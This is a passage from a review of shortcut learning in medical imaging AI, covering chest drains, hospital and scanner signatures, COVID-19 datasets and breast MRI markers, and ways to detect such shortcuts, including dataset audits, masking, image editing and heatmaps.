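Seah and colleagues think that Annalise CXR resisted the shortcut because its training data had labels for 124 findings, including drains. Their evidence is circumstantial. The AUC fell most for patients who were lying or half-sitting, the only subgroup they tested that had no matching label in training. But a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down, as they acknowledge, so the AUC might have fallen anyway. They also suggest that the program may recognise pneumothorax well enough without other clues.

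Labelling drains does not by itself stop a model from using them to predict pneumothorax. Each finding normally has its own output and loss, so if drains and pneumothorax often appear together in the training films, using the drain still lowers the pneumothorax loss. The labels could even help the encoder recognise drains more reliably. Their benefit may therefore be indirect, because developers can use them to check how closely drains and pneumothorax are linked and add films that break the link, such as those showing a drain beside a re-expanded lung. Careful labelling may also catch small collapses that the reports left out, which would make the pneumothorax labels match the appearance of the lung more closely.

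The IBM results are also inconclusive. The drain detector was a separate network, so its labels probably did not help train the pneumothorax part. One component, which looked at the whole lung region, had an AUC of 0.941 with or without tubes. Another looked only at patches from the top and bottom of each lung, and its AUC fell from 0.946 to 0.878 without tubes. Evidently either the design of the network or the patches' own labels affected the result.

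Labels that show where the disease is have a clearer rationale. When a label records only whether the disease is present, evidence from a drain can lower the loss just as well as evidence from the lung. But finding the drain does not help a network trace the edge of the collapsed lung. Rueckel and colleagues, some of them from Siemens Healthineers, trained two versions of a network that both detects pneumothorax and outlines it. Annotators had outlined the collapse in 47% of the pneumothorax films used to train one version and in all of those used to train the other.

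| Pneumothorax films with outlines | AUC, with tubes | AUC, without tubes |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| 100% | 0.892 | 0.831 |

The gap shrank from 0.166 to 0.061, and for collapses wider than 1 cm it was no longer statistically significant. It persisted especially for small collapses, many of which were left out of the training set because they were too narrow to outline.

Apart from the outlines, the better version also learned from films from many more hospitals, including a few from the Munich hospital that supplied the test films, and its developers stopped using positive labels that software had extracted from reports. Any of these changes could have helped. The version with outlines on nearly half of its positive films still had a very large gap, which suggests that outlining only some of the films achieves little. One advantage of outlining the lung's edge is that it should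 work against markers the developers haven't noticed as well as against drains.

### Inside a pretrained image-and-text model

Newer medical models often learn from both radiographs and the text of radiology reports. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models without further training. They measured how closely each radiograph matched two short phrases, one naming the disease and one meaning "no findings", and converted the two scores into a probability. Five of the models did better on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without. The sixth did no better than chance on pneumothorax overall, so its performance had little room to fall when drains were absent.

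One of the five, MedCLIP, ranked patients well but gave nearly everyone a probability close to 0.5, which was odd because a model relying on a shortcut should be overconfident. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) investigated where in the model the drain might affect its predictions. MedCLIP's image encoder processes a film in 16 successive blocks. The researchers left the encoder unchanged and attached a probe, a very simple classifier that tries to predict the disease from the features available at that point, to each block and another at the end. They trained the 17 probes on NIH films and measured each one's confidence as the distance of its probability from 0.5.

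Confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for films with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among the films without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues take this as a sign that the network detects the drain in its later blocks. This agrees with the earlier experiments on artificial markers, in which a localised object affected later layers than faint noise did.

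The late rise is weak evidence of a shortcut, however, because it also occurred in pneumothorax films without a drain. Block 13 may be where the encoder's features become detailed enough to reveal a collapsed lung. The difference among films without a pneumothorax is stronger evidence, since the drain should not matter there. But a distance from 0.5 does not show whether the probe had become more confident that disease was present or that it was absent, and patients with drains also differ from the rest in other ways.

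The final probe was overconfident, meaning its probabilities were more extreme than the actual frequency of disease justified. So the probabilities near 0.5 had depended on how the earlier study used the model. The final probe was overconfident on films with and without drains, though slightly less so on those with drains. This makes it hard to attribute the poor calibration to the drain, especially since the probes for an enlarged heart were also overconfident.

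The final probe's AUC was 0.840 for films with drains and 0.812 for films without, a far smaller gap than in the earlier studies. MedCLIP may still be influenced by drains. In the group with drains, the films without a pneumothorax also had drains, at least according to the labels, so a drain that raised every film's score equally would not affect that group's AUC. In the experiments by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, the films without a pneumothorax never had a drain, so drains could help to separate them from the films with a pneumothorax.

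The drain labels are another problem. People labelled the drains in the pneumothorax films, 63% of which had one. That is lower than Oakden-Rayner's 80% and close to the share that would fit his overall AUC, although the two test sets may not be identical. A network trained only on those films labelled all the others. It found drains in 46% of them, which looks implausibly high beside the 13% in Munich. It also missed drains. Pedersen and colleagues looked closely at five images and found that three with a visible drain were labelled "no drain". Five hand-picked images cannot give an error rate, but mistakes in both directions would mix films with and without drains and hide part of any real gap between the two groups.

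The collections also had faults unrelated to drains. The NIH collection contained wrong patient ages and a greyed-out image. PadChest, a Spanish collection the researchers also used, had duplicate images, patients recorded under both sexes, and a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

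## Scans of healthy patients from another hospital, machine or position

Chest drains appear only in some films, but every scan carries a signature of its hospital, machine and patient position. If most of the healthy scans in a training set come from one machine, that machine's signature becomes a benign-class marker, and a classifier may call a diseased patient healthy because the scan came from that machine. The other machine's signature becomes a disease-class marker and can cause false alarms. Radiologists often cannot see these signatures.

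Most studies of these markers report only that the AUC fell on scans from elsewhere, which does not show how many diseased patients the classifier missed.

### Pneumonia at two hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest films from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. In the Mount Sinai set, 34.2% of films were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% in the NIH set. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The Mount Sinai labels were also more liberal, because a film was labeled positive whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

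Here, any feature that identifies a film as coming from the NIH is a marker of the benign class. The odds of pneumonia were 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH, a ratio of about 43. If an ideal classifier could tell the hospitals apart and gave a Mount Sinai film a 0.80 probability of pneumonia, it would give an NIH film with identical lungs a probability of only 0.09.

A network that Zech and colleagues trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. The metal letters that mark left and right helped, but the network could identify the hospital without them. The researchers divided 100 NIH films into 49 regions each, and on average nearly three-quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the letters would therefore not prevent a network from identifying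 the hospital.

The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from both. On Mount Sinai films alone the AUC was 0.805, and on NIH films alone it was 0.733. The combined AUC is higher because many of the pairs used to calculate it consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. On films from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815.

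Hospitals differ in many ways, so the researchers ran a more controlled experiment. They assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, new films from both hospitals | AUC, Indiana films |
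|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on films from the same two hospitals, whichever had the sicker patients. Its scores on the Indiana films fell. Those scores are imprecise, because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, but the gains on the original hospitals clearly did not extend to Indiana.

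Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem. A network distinguished portable films taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test films. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency films were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was less common in the emergency department (32.8%) than on the wards (41.1%). If an ideal classifier gave a ward patient a 0.60 probability of pneumonia, it would therefore give an emergency patient whose lungs looked the same about 0.51, a difference that would matter only in borderline cases.

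### Misses behind a sensitivity of 95%

The study could not directly show an increase in missed pneumonias because Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set so that the network always caught about 95% of the cases, as a screening program might. False alarms increased instead, with specificity falling from 70.6% on the combined films from the two training hospitals to 23.0% in Indiana. A hospital could not reset the threshold like this without first collecting labelled films of its own.

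The combined test, however, used one threshold for both hospitals, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how the network performed on the NIH patients. Mount Sinai supplied about nine in ten of the pneumonias, so the network must have caught around 95% or more of them there. At that sensitivity, its specificity on Mount Sinai films was at most about 45%. To reach 70.6% overall, its specificity on NIH films must have been at least about 77%. But catching 95% of the NIH pneumonias required a much lower threshold, at which specificity on those films was only 23%.

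The shared threshold must therefore have missed far more than 5% of the NIH pneumonias. If the scores follow the usual bell-shaped curves, an AUC of 0.733 implies that it missed about half. These misses barely lower the overall sensitivity because so few of the cases came from the NIH. The hospital marker may not explain all of them, since pneumonia may have been harder to see on the NIH films, and the two hospitals' labels differed slightly in meaning.

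Zech and colleagues said only that a network could learn to associate portable X-ray machines with pneumonia, and the network that recognised the departments in their study was not the one that detected pneumonia. Kelly and colleagues slightly overstate the study when they describe its network as having learned this association.

### Hip fractures and urgent orders

Several of the same researchers then studied hip fractures in much more detail. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip radiographs, of which 3% showed a fracture. They trained networks to predict from the image whether there was a fracture, along with 19 other things, including the patient's age and the machine that took it.

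The networks identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. Their AUC was 0.79 for predicting whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority and 0.78 for predicting the fracture itself. Urgency may affect which machine staff use and how they position the patient, so the networks could detect it from the image even though the bone doesn't show it.

To find out how much the fracture network relied on such confounders, Badgeley and colleagues compared the same 207 test films with a fracture against several sets of fracture-free films. Each set resembled the fracture films more closely than the one before.

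| What the fracture-free films had in common with the fracture films | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last comparison, the network did no better than guessing. Markers of the benign class would be whatever usually accompanied a hip without a fracture, presumably including a routine imaging order. The network would therefore be most likely to miss a fracture that nobody suspected, because that patient would have come in on a routine order. But these results are AUCs, which don't show how many such fractures were missed.

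Matching can also make a test harder for legitimate reasons. Elderly patients who have fallen may have other damage that resembles a fracture. A network that recognised the fractures themselves should still have done better than chance. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip fracture network by Gale and colleagues, its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison films. They had fewer variables to match in that dataset, so the check was less strict, but the contrast between the two networks suggests that a network can learn to recognise fractures well enough not to depend on the hospital's routines.

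Badgeley and colleagues also considered a doctor who knows that a patient has fallen and consults a network whose score already reflects the fall. The doctor may count the fall twice. In their simulation, treating the network's score and the patient's details as separate evidence gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The average loss is small, but it could be larger for individual patients.

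### COVID-19 films from separate collections

In the hospital studies, each source contained both sick and healthy patients. Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on data with almost no such overlap. They took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays without COVID-19 from another, so a model could use any difference between the collections to predict the diagnosis.

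*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, reproduced this approach. The COVID-19 films came from GitHub-COVID, a set of 408 radiographs gathered from scientific publications and websites. The comparison films came from the NIH collection. Some showed other illnesses, but none showed COVID-19 because they predated the disease.

Every trait of the NIH films thus marked the benign class and appeared in no COVID-19 case, like the stickers from SONIC. The researchers' table lists 312 COVID-19 films, all from the other collection. Adding half a count to the empty cell, as before, gives NIH traits a likelihood ratio of about 0.0016. If the lungs alone gave a film a 90% probability of COVID-19, looking like an NIH film would lower that to about 1.4%.

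DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset that they expected to be less biased. Its two collections, PadChest and BIMCV-COVID-19+, came from the same region of Spain, but all the COVID-19 films were still in BIMCV-COVID-19+. They tested each network on new films from the dataset it was trained on, then on the other dataset.

| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and GitHub-COVID | 0.992 | 0.76 |
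| PadChest and BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Measured from 0.5, the score expected from guessing, the first network lost about half of its performance and the second about 60%. It did not help to use hospitals from one region, use simpler networks, or count a film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study of COVID-19 films, likewise found that five network designs were about equally good at detecting differences in contrast and sharpness. The weakness evidently comes more from the data than from the choice of network.

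The networks sometimes used the lungs, but they also used the letters marking left and right, arrows drawn on the published films, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The position of the shoulders also mattered because they tended to be higher in the frame on COVID-19 films.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters directly by swapping them between a film with COVID-19 and one without. The letter from the COVID-19 film raised the other film's predicted probability of disease from about one in a million to almost 50%. In the opposite direction, which could produce a missed case, the letter from the COVID-free film divided the predicted odds of disease by about 280. The COVID-19 film still scored 99% because its original score was so high, but the same reduction would have pushed any film that started below about 99.6% under a 50% threshold.

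Both changes were larger than those from nearly all of 1,000 random swaps of the same size, so the letters themselves caused them. But this was a single pair of films. The study's main result is the fall in AUC, and it did not measure how often a benign-class marker makes the model miss a COVID-19 case.

Some of the usual remedies also fail when source and diagnosis are perfectly linked, as Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021). One common remedy is to train a network to ignore the source of each film. But if the source always matches the diagnosis, a network that can't tell the sources apart can't tell sick patients from healthy ones either.

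These particular detectors probably put few patients at risk. In Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts*, DeGrave called it "safe to assume" that clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

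### How a shortcut can pass an external test

The external AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 may still overstate how well the networks detect the disease. Shoulder position differed in both datasets, so a network could use it as a shortcut in both. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on films from outside their training data, with AUCs of at least 0.949. If sex or beam direction is linked to the disease in the same way at the new hospital, that shortcut raises the external AUC too.

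The association between beam direction and COVID-19 depends on which hospitals supply the films. In the Spanish data, 58% of the films in the COVID-19 collection were front-to-back views, against 5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 12 in favour of COVID-19. In the other dataset, 26% of the COVID-19 films and 40% of the others were front-to-back, so the view counted slightly against COVID-19. A network that learned the Spanish pattern would do worse on the other dataset, so testing it there would reveal at least part of the problem.

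But many hospitals resemble the Spanish ones in this respect, because staff often take front-to-back films of patients who are too ill to stand. A model that uses the shortcut would keep a high AUC when tested at these hospitals, but it would miss patients with early or mild disease who can still stand for an ordinary back-to-front film. With the Spanish figures, that view multiplies the odds of COVID-19 by 0.44, which would lower a probability of 0.60 to 0.40.

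Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that models relying on common medical practice "may even generalize well" and still have little clinical use. A more informative external test would report sensitivity separately for diseased patients imaged in each view.

### Field strength and the direction of breast scans

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) controlled the link between marker and diagnosis in *SpurBreast*, which uses magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of more than 900 patients with invasive breast cancer at one university hospital. Each scan has about 250 slices, some of which pass through the tumour. The task was to tell slices with a tumour from slices without one, so even the "healthy" images came from patients with cancer.

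For one training set, the researchers took every tumour slice from 1.5-tesla scanners and every tumour-free slice from 3-tesla scanners. The higher field strength therefore marked the benign class, although people cannot tell the two kinds of image apart by eye. In another training set, the tumour slices faced up and the tumour-free slices faced down. The validation images followed the same rule as the training images. The test images came from 150 other patients and had no deliberate link between marker and diagnosis.

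| Benign-class marker | Network | Accuracy, aligned validation images | Accuracy, test images | Tumour slices caught in the test | Tumour-free slices cleared in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-tesla scanner | ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 3-tesla scanner | ViT-B | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Facing down | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Facing down | ViT-B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

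Reading the last two columns as sensitivity and specificity is an inference. Won and colleagues label these figures positive and negative predictive value, but that cannot be right if all the networks were tested on the same images, because tumours would have to appear in about 60% of the slices for one row and 2% for another. The figures do make sense as sensitivity and specificity, since they average out to the accuracy in every row if half of the slices show a tumour.

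On this reading, the networks that had learned to rely on slice direction missed 95% or 96% of the tumour slices. This is probably because nearly all the test images faced down, the direction the networks associated with the benign class, so they called almost every image tumour-free. Networks of the same designs trained on randomly chosen patients detected roughly 70% to 78% of the tumour slices.

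The scanner networks missed 38% and 34% of the tumour slices. Won and colleagues report that the model labelled all 1.5-tesla images as tumours and all 3-tesla images as tumour-free. Each patient contributed slices with and without a tumour from one scanner, so a network that relied only on the scanner should flag about the same share of each. The ResNet-50 results fit this well, with 62% of the slices with a tumour flagged and 59% of those without. The researchers did not build a fully misaligned test set, with tumours only on 3-tesla scans, but a network that labelled images by scanner in this way would get nearly every image in it wrong.

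The researchers repeated both experiments ten times with different patients. Each time, validation accuracy reached about 100% within a few passes through the data, while test accuracy stayed near 50%. Other traits lowered test accuracy far less, even though the researchers tied them to the diagnosis just as completely. Networks trained with ethnicity, menopause or type of surgery linked to the diagnosis had test accuracies between 69% and 77%, compared with about 80% for networks trained without such a link. These traits are presumably much harder to detect in a slice than the scanner's signature or the direction of the breast.

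The experiment is close to a radiological version of the sticker beside a melanoma, because it pairs real tumours with a marker of the benign class and reports the miss rate. But the researchers created the link between scanner and tumours themselves, and a hospital is unlikely to collect all its tumour images from one scanner and all its tumour-free images from another.

### Text and callipers on ultrasound images

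Ultrasound images often contain marks from routine scanning that a model could learn to use as shortcuts. To measure a lump, the operator places callipers, usually small crosses, at its edges on the screen, and the machine may save them with the image. Operators also type labels on the image, such as the side of the body or the position of the lump.

If a training set contrasts lumps with normal tissue, callipers mark the disease class much as a chest drain does, because the operator places them after finding something. A lump that the operator missed would have no callipers, so a classifier that relied on them could miss it too.

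If the training set contains only benign and malignant lumps, calliper marks could be associated with either class. If the benign images came from a clinic that usually saved them with the marks, and the cancers from a research collection that mostly lacked them, a model could learn to treat the marks as a sign of a benign lump and miss a cancer in an image that has them. Typed text could have the same effect if the two sources used different labels or fonts.

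No published study appears to have measured this error in breast ultrasound, thyroid ultrasound or mammography by counting the cancers missed when the image contains a marker that occurs naturally with benign lesions. Ultrasound would suit such a study because operators often save the same view with and without callipers, so researchers could compare a classifier's outputs on two unedited images of the same cancer.

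## How shortcuts are found

Pasting stickers beside melanomas in images showed how often a sticker causes a network to miss the cancer, but researchers could run that test only because they already suspected stickers. Other tests don't require researchers to suspect a particular shortcut. Some require only a dataset and its records, some require a trained network and a few hours of a clinician's time, and one requires only the location of the disease in the image.

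### Scoring a dataset before training

G-AUDIT checks a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic network on it. It gives two scores to each recorded attribute of the images, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph. A team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration describes the method in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025).

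The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute tells about the diagnosis:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the attribute A. For the ISIC patches, knowing whether a photograph had one lowered a simple program's average loss from 0.357 to 0.291, so the patch's utility is 0.066. (G-AUDIT rescales its scores and corrects them for chance, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the published ones.)

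The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can read the attribute from the image. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute and compare its predictions with the records, using only images it did not train on. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, because it must help predict the diagnosis and be detectable in the image.

A network trained to detect an attribute may guess it by diagnosing the lesion when the two are correlated. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of G-AUDIT. They left the skin images unchanged, invented "artefact" labels that were correlated with malignancy, and trained networks to predict these labels. The networks did much better than chance, but when the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the detectability score was indistinguishable from zero. G-AUDIT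 therefore trains separate attribute networks for benign and malignant images.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, leaving out those with missing records.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
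| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original image size rank highest. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, so the networks could not read the original size from the dimensions. They must have detected something correlated with it, and Drenkow and colleagues suggest the camera or the clinic.

To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark with about the same utility to the training images, then tested the network on images in which the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the mark kept its usual link to the diagnosis. This is a worst-case estimate, because the mark was perfectly visible and the test images were as misleading as possible.

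That analysis did not include rulers. Pavlak and colleagues had included them in 2023 in their analysis of HAM10000, a smaller collection of skin images from two sites. They ranked image source as the greatest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and surgical ink. In both collections, likely traces of a camera or clinic ranked above the attributes people usually worry about.

The scores seem to track real harm. In tests with artificial artefacts, Pavlak and colleagues found that networks lost more AUC when the artefact had a higher utility, and that among artefacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger losses. Their method missed four of 36 combinations, all involving very light image compression that had almost no effect on the diagnosis.

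The main weakness of utility for finding shortcuts that cause missed cancers is that it is an average over the whole dataset. Suppose that 10% of lesions are malignant and that a sticker appears on 2% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. The sticker's utility, before rescaling, is about 0.002, roughly a thirtieth of the ISIC patch's. Yet every training image with the sticker is benign, so a network that learned to associate the sticker with benign lesions could miss a melanoma beside it as confidently as one beside a patch. Utility also has no direction, so someone has to look at the counts in each class to tell a benign-class marker from a disease-class one.

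### Counting errors in four groups

A more direct test is to examine a trained network's errors. The tester sorts the test images into four groups, by whether the patient has the disease and whether the marker is present, and applies the same threshold to all four. If the network associates the marker with benign findings, its sensitivity should be lower among diseased patients with the marker than among those without it.

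*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* gives the example of networks trained to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 chest radiographs, in which almost all the women had an effusion and almost all the men did not. Being male therefore marked the benign class. Only 50 radiographs broke the pattern, 25 of men with an effusion and 25 of women without one.

On a test set with the two sexes balanced within each diagnosis, one network's accuracy averaged 65.6% across the two diagnoses. In the worst of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis, its accuracy was 25.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A random split of the training collection would hardly have revealed this, because only about five in every 1,000 films would have been misaligned.

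Worst-group accuracy is a common way to summarise such a test, but it doesn't distinguish missed effusions from false alarms. If the network followed the shortcut, the worst group would be either men with an effusion, whom it missed, or women without one, whom it wrongly flagged. A clinic needs to know which, so the results should report accuracy for all four groups.

The test requires labels for the marker and diseased patients who have it. The ISIC archive has no diseased patients with patches. Even where such cases exist, a handful gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If a network detects 16 of 20 cancers that have the marker, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

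### Looking through the mistakes

A clinician can sometimes find the marker without any labels by reviewing the model's mistakes, as a radiologist did when he noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain. This takes little effort and requires no theory about what went wrong, but it works only if the marker is visible and the test set contains the mistakes it causes.

Reviewing a network's errors can miss shortcuts based on markers that appear only in benign images. No reviewer could have found the SONIC stickers by looking through the missed melanomas in ISIC, because no melanoma in the archive has a sticker. The stickers would have been obvious among the images that the network most confidently classified as benign, but people who review errors don't normally look at those images because the classifications are correct.

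### When the groups have no labels

Hospitals often don't record the details needed for a four-group test. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPRA, a method that tries to infer them from the images. Users choose attributes, such as age or the lesion's location on the body, and obtain a network that predicts each one. They then correct the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with known attributes, and compare the diagnostic network's accuracy across the inferred groups.

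Li and colleagues found that the largest performance gap in HAM10000 was between body sites, at 50.3 percentage points. In a collection of eye photographs, the largest gap was between age groups, at 18.2 points. Neither gap proves a shortcut exists, since some body sites may have harder lesions or fewer training images. But a developer who saw only the average accuracy would not know where to look for one.

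CAPRA is meant to find hidden groups, but it can't find an attribute that nobody has named. Free clustering might, because it groups images by their features, or by which parts of them influenced the network, and people then work out what each group has in common. Li and colleagues compared CAPRA with ExMap, a method of the second kind. For skin lesions, ExMap's groups matched the true body sites 27.8% of the time, compared with 81.7% for CAPRA. ExMap did better on chest films, where its groups matched the direction of the X-ray beam 84.2% of the time, compared with 70.5% for CAPRA.

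This comparison favours CAPRA, which was given the features to look for. ExMap's success with beam direction is the more encouraging result for finding unknown markers, because networks use this kind of acquisition trait as a shortcut. However, its failure with body sites shows that ExMap is not reliable.

Inferred groups can also hide a disparity. On HAM10000, accuracy differed by 33.4 points between the true groups but by only 10.8 points between the groups CAPRA inferred. Li and colleagues treat a smaller gap as better, which makes sense if the aim is to train a fairer network, but an auditor who relied on the inferred groups could miss two-thirds of the disparity.

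### Covering the disease

A network that can still diagnose a photograph of a mole after the mole is blacked out must be using something else in the picture. Bissoto and colleagues ran this test on the ISIC archive in 2019. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues write in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* that the networks in that study still classified images correctly when almost no medically meaningful information remained.

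The ISIC patches alone would be enough to produce this effect. A program that detected only whether a photograph had a patch would rank the 46% of benign images with one below every cancer and rank the rest at random, which would give it an AUC of 0.73.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, ran a fuller version of the test on 93,203 chest films from the Spanish PadChest collection. They trained separate networks to detect five conditions from whole films, films with only the lungs, and films with the lungs removed. In one version of the films without lungs, they cut the lungs out along their outline. In another, they blacked out a rectangle around the lungs, because the outline itself might reveal the diagnosis.

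Even with the whole rectangle removed, the networks had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A radiology resident who looked at films without lungs found only 2 of 35 conditions, one of them an enlarged heart that was still in view. The comparison was a little unfair because the networks had trained on tens of thousands of such films and the resident had practiced on ten. Even so, the resident's result makes it unlikely that the networks were relying on ordinary signs of disease outside the rectangle.

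This experiment shows that the dataset contains shortcuts, but a network trained on whole films might not use them. Sourget and colleagues tested this by running networks trained on whole films on films with either the lungs or everything else covered. For all five conditions, the networks did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible. For three of the conditions, their performance on the lungs alone was close to guessing or worse.

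Part of this result has explanations other than shortcuts. Fluid around the lung collects at its edge, and an enlarged heart lies between the lungs, so keeping only the area inside the lung outlines removes real evidence. Performance rose sharply when the researchers kept a rectangle around the lungs instead. The networks also hadn't trained on anything like the covered films.

The most extreme form of covering is to remove the whole image. Sourget and colleagues trained simple statistical models on only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. These models reached an average AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. This check takes very little effort, and a network should clearly beat such a baseline before anyone concludes that it can interpret X-rays. The networks trained on images without lungs did beat it, so they were using more than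 those three facts.

The networks trained with the rectangle blacked out scored between 0.52 and 0.58 on films from the NIH, so most of what they had learned applied only to the Spanish collection. The networks trained on whole films scored only somewhat higher, at 0.56 to 0.72.

Covering can also give a false all-clear. The same team tested networks for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise from the optic disc, the spot at the back of the eye where the nerve leaves. With the disc hidden, the networks were close to guessing, as they should be. But the network trained on the disc alone turned out to be extremely sensitive to the size of the visible area. When the researchers enlarged the cut-out slightly for the glaucoma images only, its AUC jumped to 1.0. The disc's overall size is not by itself a sign of glaucoma, so the network may have been looking in the right place for the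 wrong thing. (A larger cut-out also shows a little of the surrounding retina, which could have tipped it off.)

### Changing one thing in the image

An editing test adds evidence to an image, instead of removing it by covering, and leaves everything else unchanged. Pasting a sticker beside a melanoma is the simplest example. RoentMod (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds findings to chest radiographs. The user supplies a real radiograph and a short description, such as "right upper lobe mass", and an image generator redraws the radiograph with that finding.

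Two radiology readers checked 800 edited films and judged 93% of them realistic. The generator was unreliable for emphysema and small nodules, so the researchers dropped those two findings. For the other six, the readers judged that 89% to 99% of the films matched the prompt.

The researchers then took normal films, added one finding at a time, and recorded what four existing networks predicted for all the other findings. A network that recognises each disease by its own signs should raise its score for the added finding and leave unrelated scores roughly unchanged. All four networks raised other scores too. In Ark+, the least affected of the large general-purpose models, adding a lung mass raised the film's ranking for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles. In ElixrB, another of these models, the rankings for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentiles.

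Cooke and colleagues conclude that the networks treat any sign of illness as evidence for every illness. This is plausible, but some edits added more than the intended finding. Readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the films edited to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the films edited for other findings. In those cases a higher score for an enlarged heart was correct. The generator may also leave faint traces that networks can detect but people can't see. Testing the networks on films that the generator redraws without adding anything would show how much those traces affect the scores.

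The same test revealed the opposite fault in a network that Cooke and colleagues had trained partly on edited films. Each edited film had exactly one added finding, and the network learned to lower its scores for other diseases whenever it detected one. A real disease therefore acted somewhat like a benign-class marker for the others, and the network could miss one of the conditions in a patient who had two.

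RoentMod edits diseases, but not stickers, scanner noise or the letters on a film. The same approach could test those features, but someone has to know which one to edit. If a marker is associated with the benign class, it needs to be added to images that show the disease, because adding it to a healthy image would mostly lower a disease score that is already low.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours each part of an image by how much it influenced the network's answer. Many are based on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others are made by hiding parts of the image and recording how the output changes. Heatmaps are popular because they are quick to make and don't require labels for a confounding marker.

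Heatmaps are best at revealing shortcuts when the marker is a visible object some distance from the disease. In the PadChest experiments, they showed that networks used both pacemakers and the heart itself as evidence of an enlarged heart. But other heatmaps highlighted the edges of the film, which Sourget and colleagues could not explain.

A saliency map shows where in an image the network found evidence, but readers still have to guess what that evidence was. If surgical ink runs across a mole, a bright spot on the mole could mean that the network used the ink or the mole itself. The glaucoma maps highlighted the optic disc, which would have reassured most readers, but the network may have been using only the disc's size. Maps also can't highlight evidence that has no specific location, such as a faint pattern across the whole image or the absence of a chest drain.

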